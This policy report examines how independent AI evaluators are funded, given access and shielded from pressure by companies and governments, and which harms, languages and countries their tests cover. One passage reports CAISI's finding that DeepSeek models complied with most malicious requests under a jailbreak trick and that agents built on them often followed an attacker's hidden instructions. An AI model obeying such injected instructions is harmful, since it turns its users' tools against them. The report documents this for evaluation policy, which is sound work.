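The table applies the main conditions to two evaluations, AISI's July 2026 cyber test and Masakhane's academic benchmark, Uhura. "Unclear" marks points that the main public accounts do not settle.

| Condition | AISI's cyber test | Uhura |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off; access to internals unclear | No documented access to closed models' internals or to unreleased models |
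| Resources | Public funding for AISI; who paid for using the models is unclear | Free credits from OpenAI |
| Time | Unclear whether developers set a deadline | Unclear, though testing public models needs no release deadline |
| Conflicts of interest | AISI also does joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI; staff members' interests unclear | Several team members had ties to a model provider |
| Freedom of analysis | AISI published damaging findings and disagreed with Anthropic about their cause; developers' right to review the text is unclear | The team designed the test; conditions on the credits are unclear |
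| Openness about method | Number of runs, set-up and AISI's own mistakes published | Benchmark and results published |

AISI had better access, and its published findings are good evidence that it could publish freely in practice, since they embarrassed both the institute and a company it works with. Uhura tested models that were already available, so it did not need a developer's permission to begin. An unclear entry is not evidence of a breach. Most of the unclear points concern contracts or payments, and a public funder could clear them up by requiring a completed checklist in each report.

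A completed checklist can still miss a conflict of interest. One AEF-1 question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who left the company last month or have a job offer from it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks (Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures), but anyone who read only the checklist answer would have missed them.

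Other fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the four years before a paper's submission as relevant. A public funder could add a similar question to AEF-1 and bar anyone in job talks with a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. A four-year ban on former employees would go too far, because few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. AISI employs former OpenAI and Google staff, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A reasonable compromise would be to require evaluators to disclose competing interests from the past four years and to ban former employees for one year.

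Private donors can create conflicts of interest as well. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members share staff and funders with one another and with the AI industry. It also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Much of the members' money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement. Shared funders don't make the tests wrong, but public grants would reduce evaluators' need for such donors.

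### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. An embedded evaluator can examine training, internal use and security as well as the finished model, and can ask staff about them directly. Such access could solve several of the problems METR had with o3.

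More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on the conditions that evaluators embedded in AI companies would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several organisations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees and protect them from retaliation. The evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Companies could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

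Publication soon became the main dispute. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets.

A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the letter would allow, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers advance faster.

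METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and the right to share its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

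OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils a different promise, made under the White House Accord.

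Goodfire's position is also awkward because it assesses OpenAI and may be partly owned by OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose such a stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic did, the likely danger would be a report too harsh on OpenAI, which would mislead the public as much as a lenient one.

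Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic has also worked with Accenture, a consultancy, to set up a new evaluation practice. The letter's first condition would exclude the practice if it had other significant business with Anthropic.

Embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the regulator, which can punish the plant's owner. AI companies choose their own embedded evaluators and could end the arrangement. A government could send its own staff instead. At IFP's rate of about $454,000 per person, two evaluators at each of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI would cost about $4.5 million a year. That is nearly half of CAISI's 2026 appropriation, but small compared with IFP's full budget for the centre. The staff should rotate between companies so that they don't come to see themselves as colleagues of the people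 they assess.

Even excellent access doesn't guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and learn a great deal without answering the question a government cares about. A funder should therefore agree on the main questions before evaluators start work there.

### Why developers want limits

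Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. A training method can cost a lot to discover and very little to copy, so one paragraph in a public report could give it to every competitor. Details of a weakness in a model's safeguards could help criminals exploit it before the company fixes it. Each outsider with deep access also gives thieves another account to break into. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, on how to manage such risks.

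Evaluators accept much of this. SecureBio withholds biological details that it considers dangerous, and the open letter allows redactions for security and intellectual property. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who decides what to remove. A company that can remove any non-public information can use a real concern about trade secrets to hide an embarrassing result, and readers can't distinguish that from a legitimate redaction.

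It helps to separate a test's result from the explanation for it. A result such as "The model gave usable instructions in 30% of cases" reveals no training method, so a company should rarely be able to block its publication, but an account of why the model failed may reveal one. This separation was difficult in METR's assessment of Anthropic because the result concerned the company's research itself, so most of the evidence was also a trade secret.

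Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to share such material safely. A few members of the evaluation team could read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, could receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one. Unlike private evaluators, public institutes such as AISI or CAISI could have staff with security clearance read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the shorter one is a fair summary. This would work only if the institute could publish a negative answer without the company's consent.

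Developers also invite outside assessors for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes assessors who apply their own methods from those who supply expertise or staff a developer lacks. Outside methods can reveal problems the company's own tests miss, so they deserve public support. Supplying extra staff mainly helps the developer, so the developer should pay for it.

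### Protecting researchers from legal action

AISI tests safeguards with the developers' permission. University researchers are often freer to publish, but they may violate a company's terms of use if they try to break the same safeguards without permission. The company could close their accounts or sue, and in some countries a prosecutor might treat the attempt as unauthorised access to a computer. Even a small risk of this can discourage researchers whose universities don't want a dispute with a large company.

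In 2024, experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for third-party evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", rules that would protect researchers and auditors only if they act in good faith and follow established good practice. For example, a researcher might have to use only their own accounts, avoid other people's data and give the company time to fix a fault before publishing it. Many software companies already promise similar protection to people who report security flaws.

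The main objection to a broad safe harbour is that it could leave victims with nobody to sue. The cyber tests of 2026 showed that this danger is real. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to avoid a "liability gap". The simplest way to do this is to stop developers from suing over honest research but let anyone else who is harmed claim compensation.

A safe harbour also doesn't oblige a company to provide access. The company could still close a critic's account without giving a reason, so a good rule would require it to explain the closure and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. Until such laws exist, governments could use their voluntary agreements with developers to secure a promise not to sue good-faith researchers. Funders could also set aside money for legal advice in their grants. On a £200,000 project, 3% would provide £6,000, enough for a lawyer to review the plan before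 testing starts but far too little to defend a lawsuit. The funder could cover that rarer cost through one insurance policy for all its grant holders.

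## Protecting the findings from the government that pays

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. AISI kept its money, its staff and its agreements with the companies, but it could not test the models without access to them. Governments can also change the remit, budget or leadership of the institutes they fund, and decide what those institutes publish and what stays classified.

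Since 2025 the British and American governments have openly used some of these powers to change what evaluators study. There is much less evidence that officials have changed the evaluators' findings.

### New names and new remits

When British ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected ministers made this decision in public, and AISI could still report what it found on its other subjects. But anyone who wants a public test of whether a recruitment system discriminates now has to look elsewhere.

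The American change in June 2025 went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is trade policy. An evaluator that defends American companies abroad has a reason to avoid findings that would help a foreign regulator, although no public evidence shows that CAISI has withheld one.

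A month later, the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Many evaluators use that framework to define a trustworthy system, so the edit could affect tests that the government neither runs nor pays for.

### Money, leadership and AISI's new home

A funder can also steer research by cancelling grants. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began ending hundreds of existing grants, including some for research on misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. Few of these grants concerned AI evaluation, but the cancellations show that a government can withdraw a grant much as a company can withdraw free credits.

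Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025, shortly after the change of president. Her departure alone is not evidence that anyone objected to the institute's findings. The case of Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, is clearer. President Trump dismissed her in August 2025, on the day her bureau published weak employment figures. He said, without evidence, that the figures were rigged.

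AISI's move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026 is harder to judge. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, could make it without a vote in Parliament. It brings AISI closer to the people who can act on its warnings, but also to policies that its findings might help or undermine. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. His office therefore has a reason to welcome alarming results, though it also has a reason to welcome reassuring ones, because the government plans to use leading AI models to defend its own departments against cyber-attacks.

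AISI published its frank account of the July cyber test after the move, but a finding that embarrassed the prime minister would better test its freedom to publish.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

The United States has moved some of its most sensitive testing out of public view. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The two fit together as follows:

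1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities against a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

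The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May would have allowed 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. One person would need more than half of the roughly 21 working days in a 30-day period to read the logs of the agent test costed earlier.

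CAISI has no role of its own in the order. The lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements, but an intelligence agency decides which ones are dangerous enough for the order to cover.

US officials finished the voluntary AI testing framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They did not publish the document, the testing metrics or a start date at the time (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 4 August they met with more than a dozen companies to discuss the framework. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that only those companies would learn the details (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

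*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models. Any evaluator can test such a model once it is released, so the public loses little information through the exemption. The exemption matters more for safety, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The word "voluntary" also needs caution. In mid-June, 高 recounts, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a security risk in its model. A White House official disputed part of this account, telling CNBC that the government does not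 approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

Developers had also recently seen the administration try to punish and ban Anthropic in a dispute with the company. A federal judge ruled those attempts unlawful in August, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Other companies could reasonably conclude from the case, though it was not about evaluation, that cooperating was safer than winning in court months later.

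### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 1 September 2026 the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued four parts of the government under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group sued because, it alleges, the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and who can use them, without any law from Congress. The documents it is suing for are the best way to check this allegation.

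Two weeks later the group narrowed its request. It now seeks:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws
- the documents that identify the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release anything more. Its list of withheld material, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework itself is seven pages long.

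Of the 30 records listed, 28 are messages to AI companies that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished. The government was therefore clearing users of unreleased models. This is consistent with the official's denial that it approves releases, but it makes the denial less reassuring. The government cited a draft of an executive order from May as its legal authority.

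The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists. The confidentiality argument is plausible for the names but weaker for the framework's general rules, which officials have already shown to a room full of competing companies. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

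### The models AISI could not test

The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

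Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and said that only American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, but neither company would comment on the request.

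The request resembles the sequence in Executive Order 14409, in which the government goes first and partners follow. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the request came from it.

The White House reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the news to a Telegraph report of 11 October and includes no immediate comment from the White House or the companies. Butcher adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, and that it also covers Google DeepMind. He writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but the other reports describe a request. In either case, AISI could not have forced the companies to keep sharing, because its agreements with them were voluntary.

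AISI did eventually study Mythos 5.1 as one of the eight models in its follow-up to the July incident, but it lost time. If American testers use their full 30 days and the developer then releases a model to its partners, British results will arrive after those partners have begun using it. More British money would not solve this, but a treaty, a written promise from Washington, or a strong developer outside the United States might.

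### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan called for CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

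DeepSeek's models did worse than the American ones in nearly every respect. When testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives. One American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's at 35% lower cost.

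Lutnick used the release to declare that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation a political attack dressed as science and pointed out that it had found no backdoor or data theft.

The design has weaknesses that don't depend on anyone's motives. CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, while most of the American models were available only through their developers' services, which can add safeguards of their own. Some of the gap may reflect the difference between open and closed models rather than between Chinese and American ones. The test of political narratives covered only one government's propaganda. With models from only two countries, a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek's failings are typical of Chinese companies, of open models or only of DeepSeek. Adding an open model from France's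 Mistral would have helped.

Some of these objections have reasonable answers. Many businesses run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, so the downloaded version is the one they need to know about. The American models in the comparison included an open one, gpt-oss. A government that buys software has a particular reason to look for a rival state's propaganda. A model that obeys attackers is a problem even if it has no backdoor.

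CAISI's later work has not been uniformly hostile. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It also found the model heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, and an agency writing propaganda would probably have left out the English result.

The government clearly chose the subject of the evaluation and how to publicize it. Nobody has shown that it changed a score, and outsiders can check part of the result because DeepSeek's weights are public. A useful next step would be for CAISI to publish a report with the same headings on each leading American model. If it examines only foreign models for political bias, even accurate reports will give buyers a distorted picture.

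### The case for close government control

Some tests can't be done without the government. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, the tester has to know the right answer, which is usually classified. Some methods for attacking computer networks are classified too. Without an expert who has security clearance, a private evaluator could report that an answer looked plausible, but not whether it would work.

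Secrecy also protects people, because a report that a particular model is good at attacking one kind of industrial controller would help criminals choose their tools. A classified benchmark also works as held-out data. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that early government access could reveal vulnerabilities sooner, but warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

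The democratic argument is that voters can remove a minister but not the board of a non-profit. An independent institute with a large budget and access to dangerous models would hold real power, and an elected official should answer for how the institute uses it.

This argument supports letting ministers set priorities, but it is a poor reason to let them hide results, because voters can't judge decisions they know nothing about. Even legislators have struggled to find out what the August framework requires. Five Democratic senators reportedly wrote to the White House asking how it assesses models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. If the details must stay secret, officials could show them to a congressional committee with security clearance and publish a few harmless facts, such as how many models they tested, how many they covered and how long each review took.

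### A founding statute

Two bills would give CAISI a basis in law. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) in February. It would require NIST's director to establish the centre within 90 days. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, and would do its own assessments with public or voluntarily provided information. The House science committee unanimously approved the other bill, H.R. 9363, in June. Roll Call reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, also wanted to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too.

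A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename the centre or rewrite its duties by press release. But the mission in the Senate bill is so modest that a centre could meet it by writing guidance and testing very little. Either bill would give CAISI a legal basis, but that alone would not have stopped the president from handing the classified tests to the NSA. A stronger law would require the centre to publish its results, with narrow exceptions, and to disclose when an official had asked it to withhold a result.

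This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

### Fixed terms, outside checks and arm's-length money

A fixed term gives a director little protection if a president can end it early. McEntarfer's post had a four-year term in law, and she had served about a year and a half when the president dismissed her. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts, is better protected, because the chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's agreement to appoint or dismiss its chair. AISI could have the same rule, but Parliament would first have to make the institute a legal entity separate from the prime minister's office.

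Publishing methods has already helped critics, who could challenge the DeepSeek comparison because CAISI had named the models and explained the tests. No one can challenge the NSA's benchmark this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

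A centre sponsored by the Defense Department could catch a technical error, but it would be badly placed to resist political pressure from the department. A foreign institute has more freedom, so Washington has good reason to want AISI to test American models, and London has good reason to want CAISI to check AISI's work. The September request removed this kind of second opinion.

Replication at home is easier to guarantee. If AISI reserved 5% of its £66 million a year for outside groups to repeat its tests, those groups would have £3.3 million. At the costs worked out earlier, that would pay for building almost four agent tests from scratch or rerunning many more existing ones. AISI should not choose which results the groups check, because it could steer them away from its weakest work.

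Under arm's-length funding, ministers set the total and someone else decides who receives it. The National Science Foundation's cancelled grants show that putting an agency between ministers and evaluators is not enough if the agency can end awards when its priorities change. The terms of the contract matter more than which agency awards it. The contract should run for several years, allow cancellation only for misconduct or failure to do the work, and give the evaluator a right to appeal to someone outside the government. Paying part of the money in advance would also help, because a minister who dislikes a finding can withhold a future payment more easily than recover one already made.

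## Checking which risks, languages and countries are covered

An evaluator free of pressure from companies and ministers can still miss a harm because nobody asked it to look. A grid can reveal these gaps, which a funder's list of projects omits because it contains only what the funder paid for. Each row is a kind of harm, and each column is a stage at which an evaluator could look for it: the model alone, the finished product, or people's use of the product.

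Bias in hiring shows why the stages need separate tests. An evaluator can test the model alone by asking it to rate identical CVs with different names. A software firm then adds its own instructions and filters, which may reduce the bias or make it worse. Even a fair product can lead to unfair decisions if recruiters follow its advice for some candidates and overrule it for others, so an evaluator also has to watch recruiters use it.

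### What publicly backed tests cover

The table shows where the main publicly backed tests fall in this grid as of December 2026. A cell counts as covered if someone other than the developer ran the test and included models from the past year. "Partly" marks tests that are old, unfinished, narrow, or run by companies on their own products.

| Harm | Model alone | Finished product | Use by people |
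|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered: DualChem; CAISI's weapons tests | Partly: AISI's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | Partly: DualChem's comparison of people with and without AI |
| Cyber-attacks | Covered: AISI's cyber ranges | Partly: CAISI's 2025 study of hijacked agents | Gap |
| Loss of control | Covered: AISI's simulated hacking challenges | Gap | Gap |
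| Manipulation | Partly: tests under an EU contract | Gap | Partly: AISI's planned research with Microsoft |
| Bias | Partly: COMPL-AI's 2024 tests | Partly: AI Verify | Gap |
| Privacy | Partly: the network's February 2025 exercise | Partly: the network's July 2025 exercise; Moonshot | Gap |
| Unreliable advice | Partly: the network's November 2024 exercise | Partly: Moonshot | Partly: NIST's ARIA pilot |

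Only three of the 21 cells count as covered, all in the first column and all for security risks that AISI and CAISI study. Twelve have partial coverage and six have none. Four of the six gaps are in the last column, probably because tests with people are slow and expensive.

Some of these entries are judgement calls, and the grid misses secret work. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time it signed its latest agreements with developers. A gap in the grid therefore means the public has no result to rely on, although officials may have one.

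Coverage in the manipulation row may improve soonest, given the EU contract and AISI's 2025 research agenda, which included AI's influence on people's opinions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. Other harms need their own rows. Bengio and colleagues call for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual release as in clinical trials. They also want researchers to measure how often AI-made abuse images harm children.

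Each language needs its own tests, because a safe reply in English is weak evidence that a model will reply safely in Hausa. With ten languages, the 21 cells become 210, which is probably more than any government could pay for. A sensible funder would start with the languages that many of its residents speak and the harms for which earlier tests found large differences from the English results.

The international network also has gaps in the countries it covers. Kenya is its only African member, and neither India nor any Latin American country belongs to it. The July 2025 exercise included tests in Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which automated judges were least reliable, without an Indian institute that could have examined the judges' mistakes.

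EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluation, runs a public site that shows which of a model's published results come from its developer and which come from outsiders. For one leading model, 31% came from the developer. Some categories had no outside results, and EvalEval advises policymakers to seek corroboration before relying on results in those categories. The site gives funders a starting point for finding missing tests, but they can't judge the quality of the tests from a count of results.

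### What developers report and what outsiders check

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, provide the best evidence on the lower rows of the grid. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

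The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 for detail. A report got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies subject by subject, so a paper on bias was very likely to discuss bias in detail, whereas a developer's report covers the model as a whole. The score measures how fully a report describes a test, not whether the test was sound.

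The decline over time is harder to dismiss because it appears within the same companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, so the decline in bias reporting may not have continued. Each quarter includes few models, and the data end in 2025.

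Ten interviews with developers suggest some reasons. One interviewee said their side downplays bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Public funding can pay for outsiders to test a model for bias, but not for reliable figures on its energy use or its data labellers' pay, because only the developer has those records. A law requiring developers to disclose these figures would help more than a grant. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned labelling and moderation work, and outsiders had little to add.

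Outsiders also concentrate on popular models. They have studied American models most, Chinese models second, and models from elsewhere much less. A government whose citizens use a locally built model should therefore test that model before paying for another study of ChatGPT.

The study provides little information for the top rows or the last column. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by AISI, METR and similar evaluators because those reports dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. They also excluded effects that appear only once people use a system.

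*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several companies' reports, and a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources paid for much of their work. If those funders all overlook a risk, language or country, the evaluators probably will too.

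### Catastrophic or everyday risks

Kalkar and colleagues argue that governments are designing independent verification for the most advanced models and the most severe harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A recruitment system that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would fall far below that threshold.

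They also argue that risk depends on how people use a model. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation. Employers, schools and hospitals need evidence about the product in their own setting, which a test of the model alone can't provide.

Their survey of American legislation gives this argument mixed support. Only three of the eight laws and proposals they list focus on catastrophic risk. Among the other five, Connecticut's pilot will assess AI systems against whatever risks the state chooses. But the three that focus on catastrophic risk have the most force, because they provide for regular audits of developers, while the others are voluntary, set up registers or commission a study.

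The paper's four co-authors, who all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, have an interest in a broader market for evaluation. Two are also at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, and the other two run FRAME, a programme at Virginia State University that tests AI in real-world use. The paper discloses the link to FRAME in a footnote and also relies on a survey from the university centre that houses FRAME. Specialists in biological and cyber risks have the opposite interest, so neither group should decide a government's priorities alone.

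Defenders of the present focus can reply that a state should first test what only it can test safely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine inspection systems, mostly American ones for high-risk industries. Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. For example, officials are heavily involved in checking aircraft safety but leave much of the testing of radio devices to private laboratories.

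Tests for weapons risks meet all four conditions. CAISI's TRAINS taskforce brings together more than ten federal agencies to test for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. Its founding members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. No university could bring together the same secret knowledge and secure buildings.

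This is a good argument about where to put government scientists, but a weak reason to leave everyday harms untested. Stein and colleagues themselves want private evaluators, under public oversight, to do much of the testing that needs only ordinary queries. They would fund both public institutes and outside auditors through a mix of taxes and industry fees. They recorded who does the inspecting in each industry but not who does it well, which limits their evidence.

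Officials don't have to do all the work themselves, even for weapons tests. In its partnership with CAISI, Scale builds and runs the benchmarks, and officials interpret the results. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish four ways to get a test developed: the government can lead the work, share it with a contractor, give a grant to a third party or leave it to the AI company. Grants work well for tests of bias and unreliable advice, because evaluators don't need a security clearance to run them.

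Without such grants, evaluators have reasons to choose other topics. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening discoveries about new models attract journalists and company founders, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests of ability. A careful study of wrong advice about housing benefit would attract less attention, although it might help more people this year. A government should therefore keep its own specialists on weapons and cyber-attacks, but reserve some grant money for the lower rows and the last column.

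### Who controls a test

A country can appear in an evaluation without having much say over it. Adan and colleagues developed a framework, called PAAI, that distinguishes participation from control by asking four questions:

- **Power:** Who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computing, data, money and model access?
- **Access:** On what terms, and for how long, can evaluators use those resources?
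- **Adequacy:** Is the test rigorous, and does it fit the place where people will use the system?
- **Independence:** Can evaluators choose what to test, publish the results, repeat the work and continue it without anyone else's approval?

The two parts of the question about power produce four arrangements. In "extractive collaboration", local people supply data or labour to a project that others design and run. In "dependent innovation", local people design the test but rely on others' resources. In "constrained independence", they design the test and control at least some of the resources, though they may be short of money or staff. In "execution without design", an institute runs a test that others designed.

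The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12. Three of the researchers independently coded every project using public documents and then settled their disagreements.

| Project | Subject | Designer | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
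| Kenya in the February 2025 exercise | Safety in Kiswahili | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Kenya in the July 2025 exercise | AI agents, including fraud | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Reasoning, mathematics and knowledge | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
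| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | A small language model | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | Opinions in tweets | African team | African team | High |
| Barcelona study | Scans of unborn babies | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Georgia Tech and Google study | Cultural bias in medical models | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
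| Qhala's critique | Flaws in OpenAI's HealthBench | African team | None used | For the critique only |
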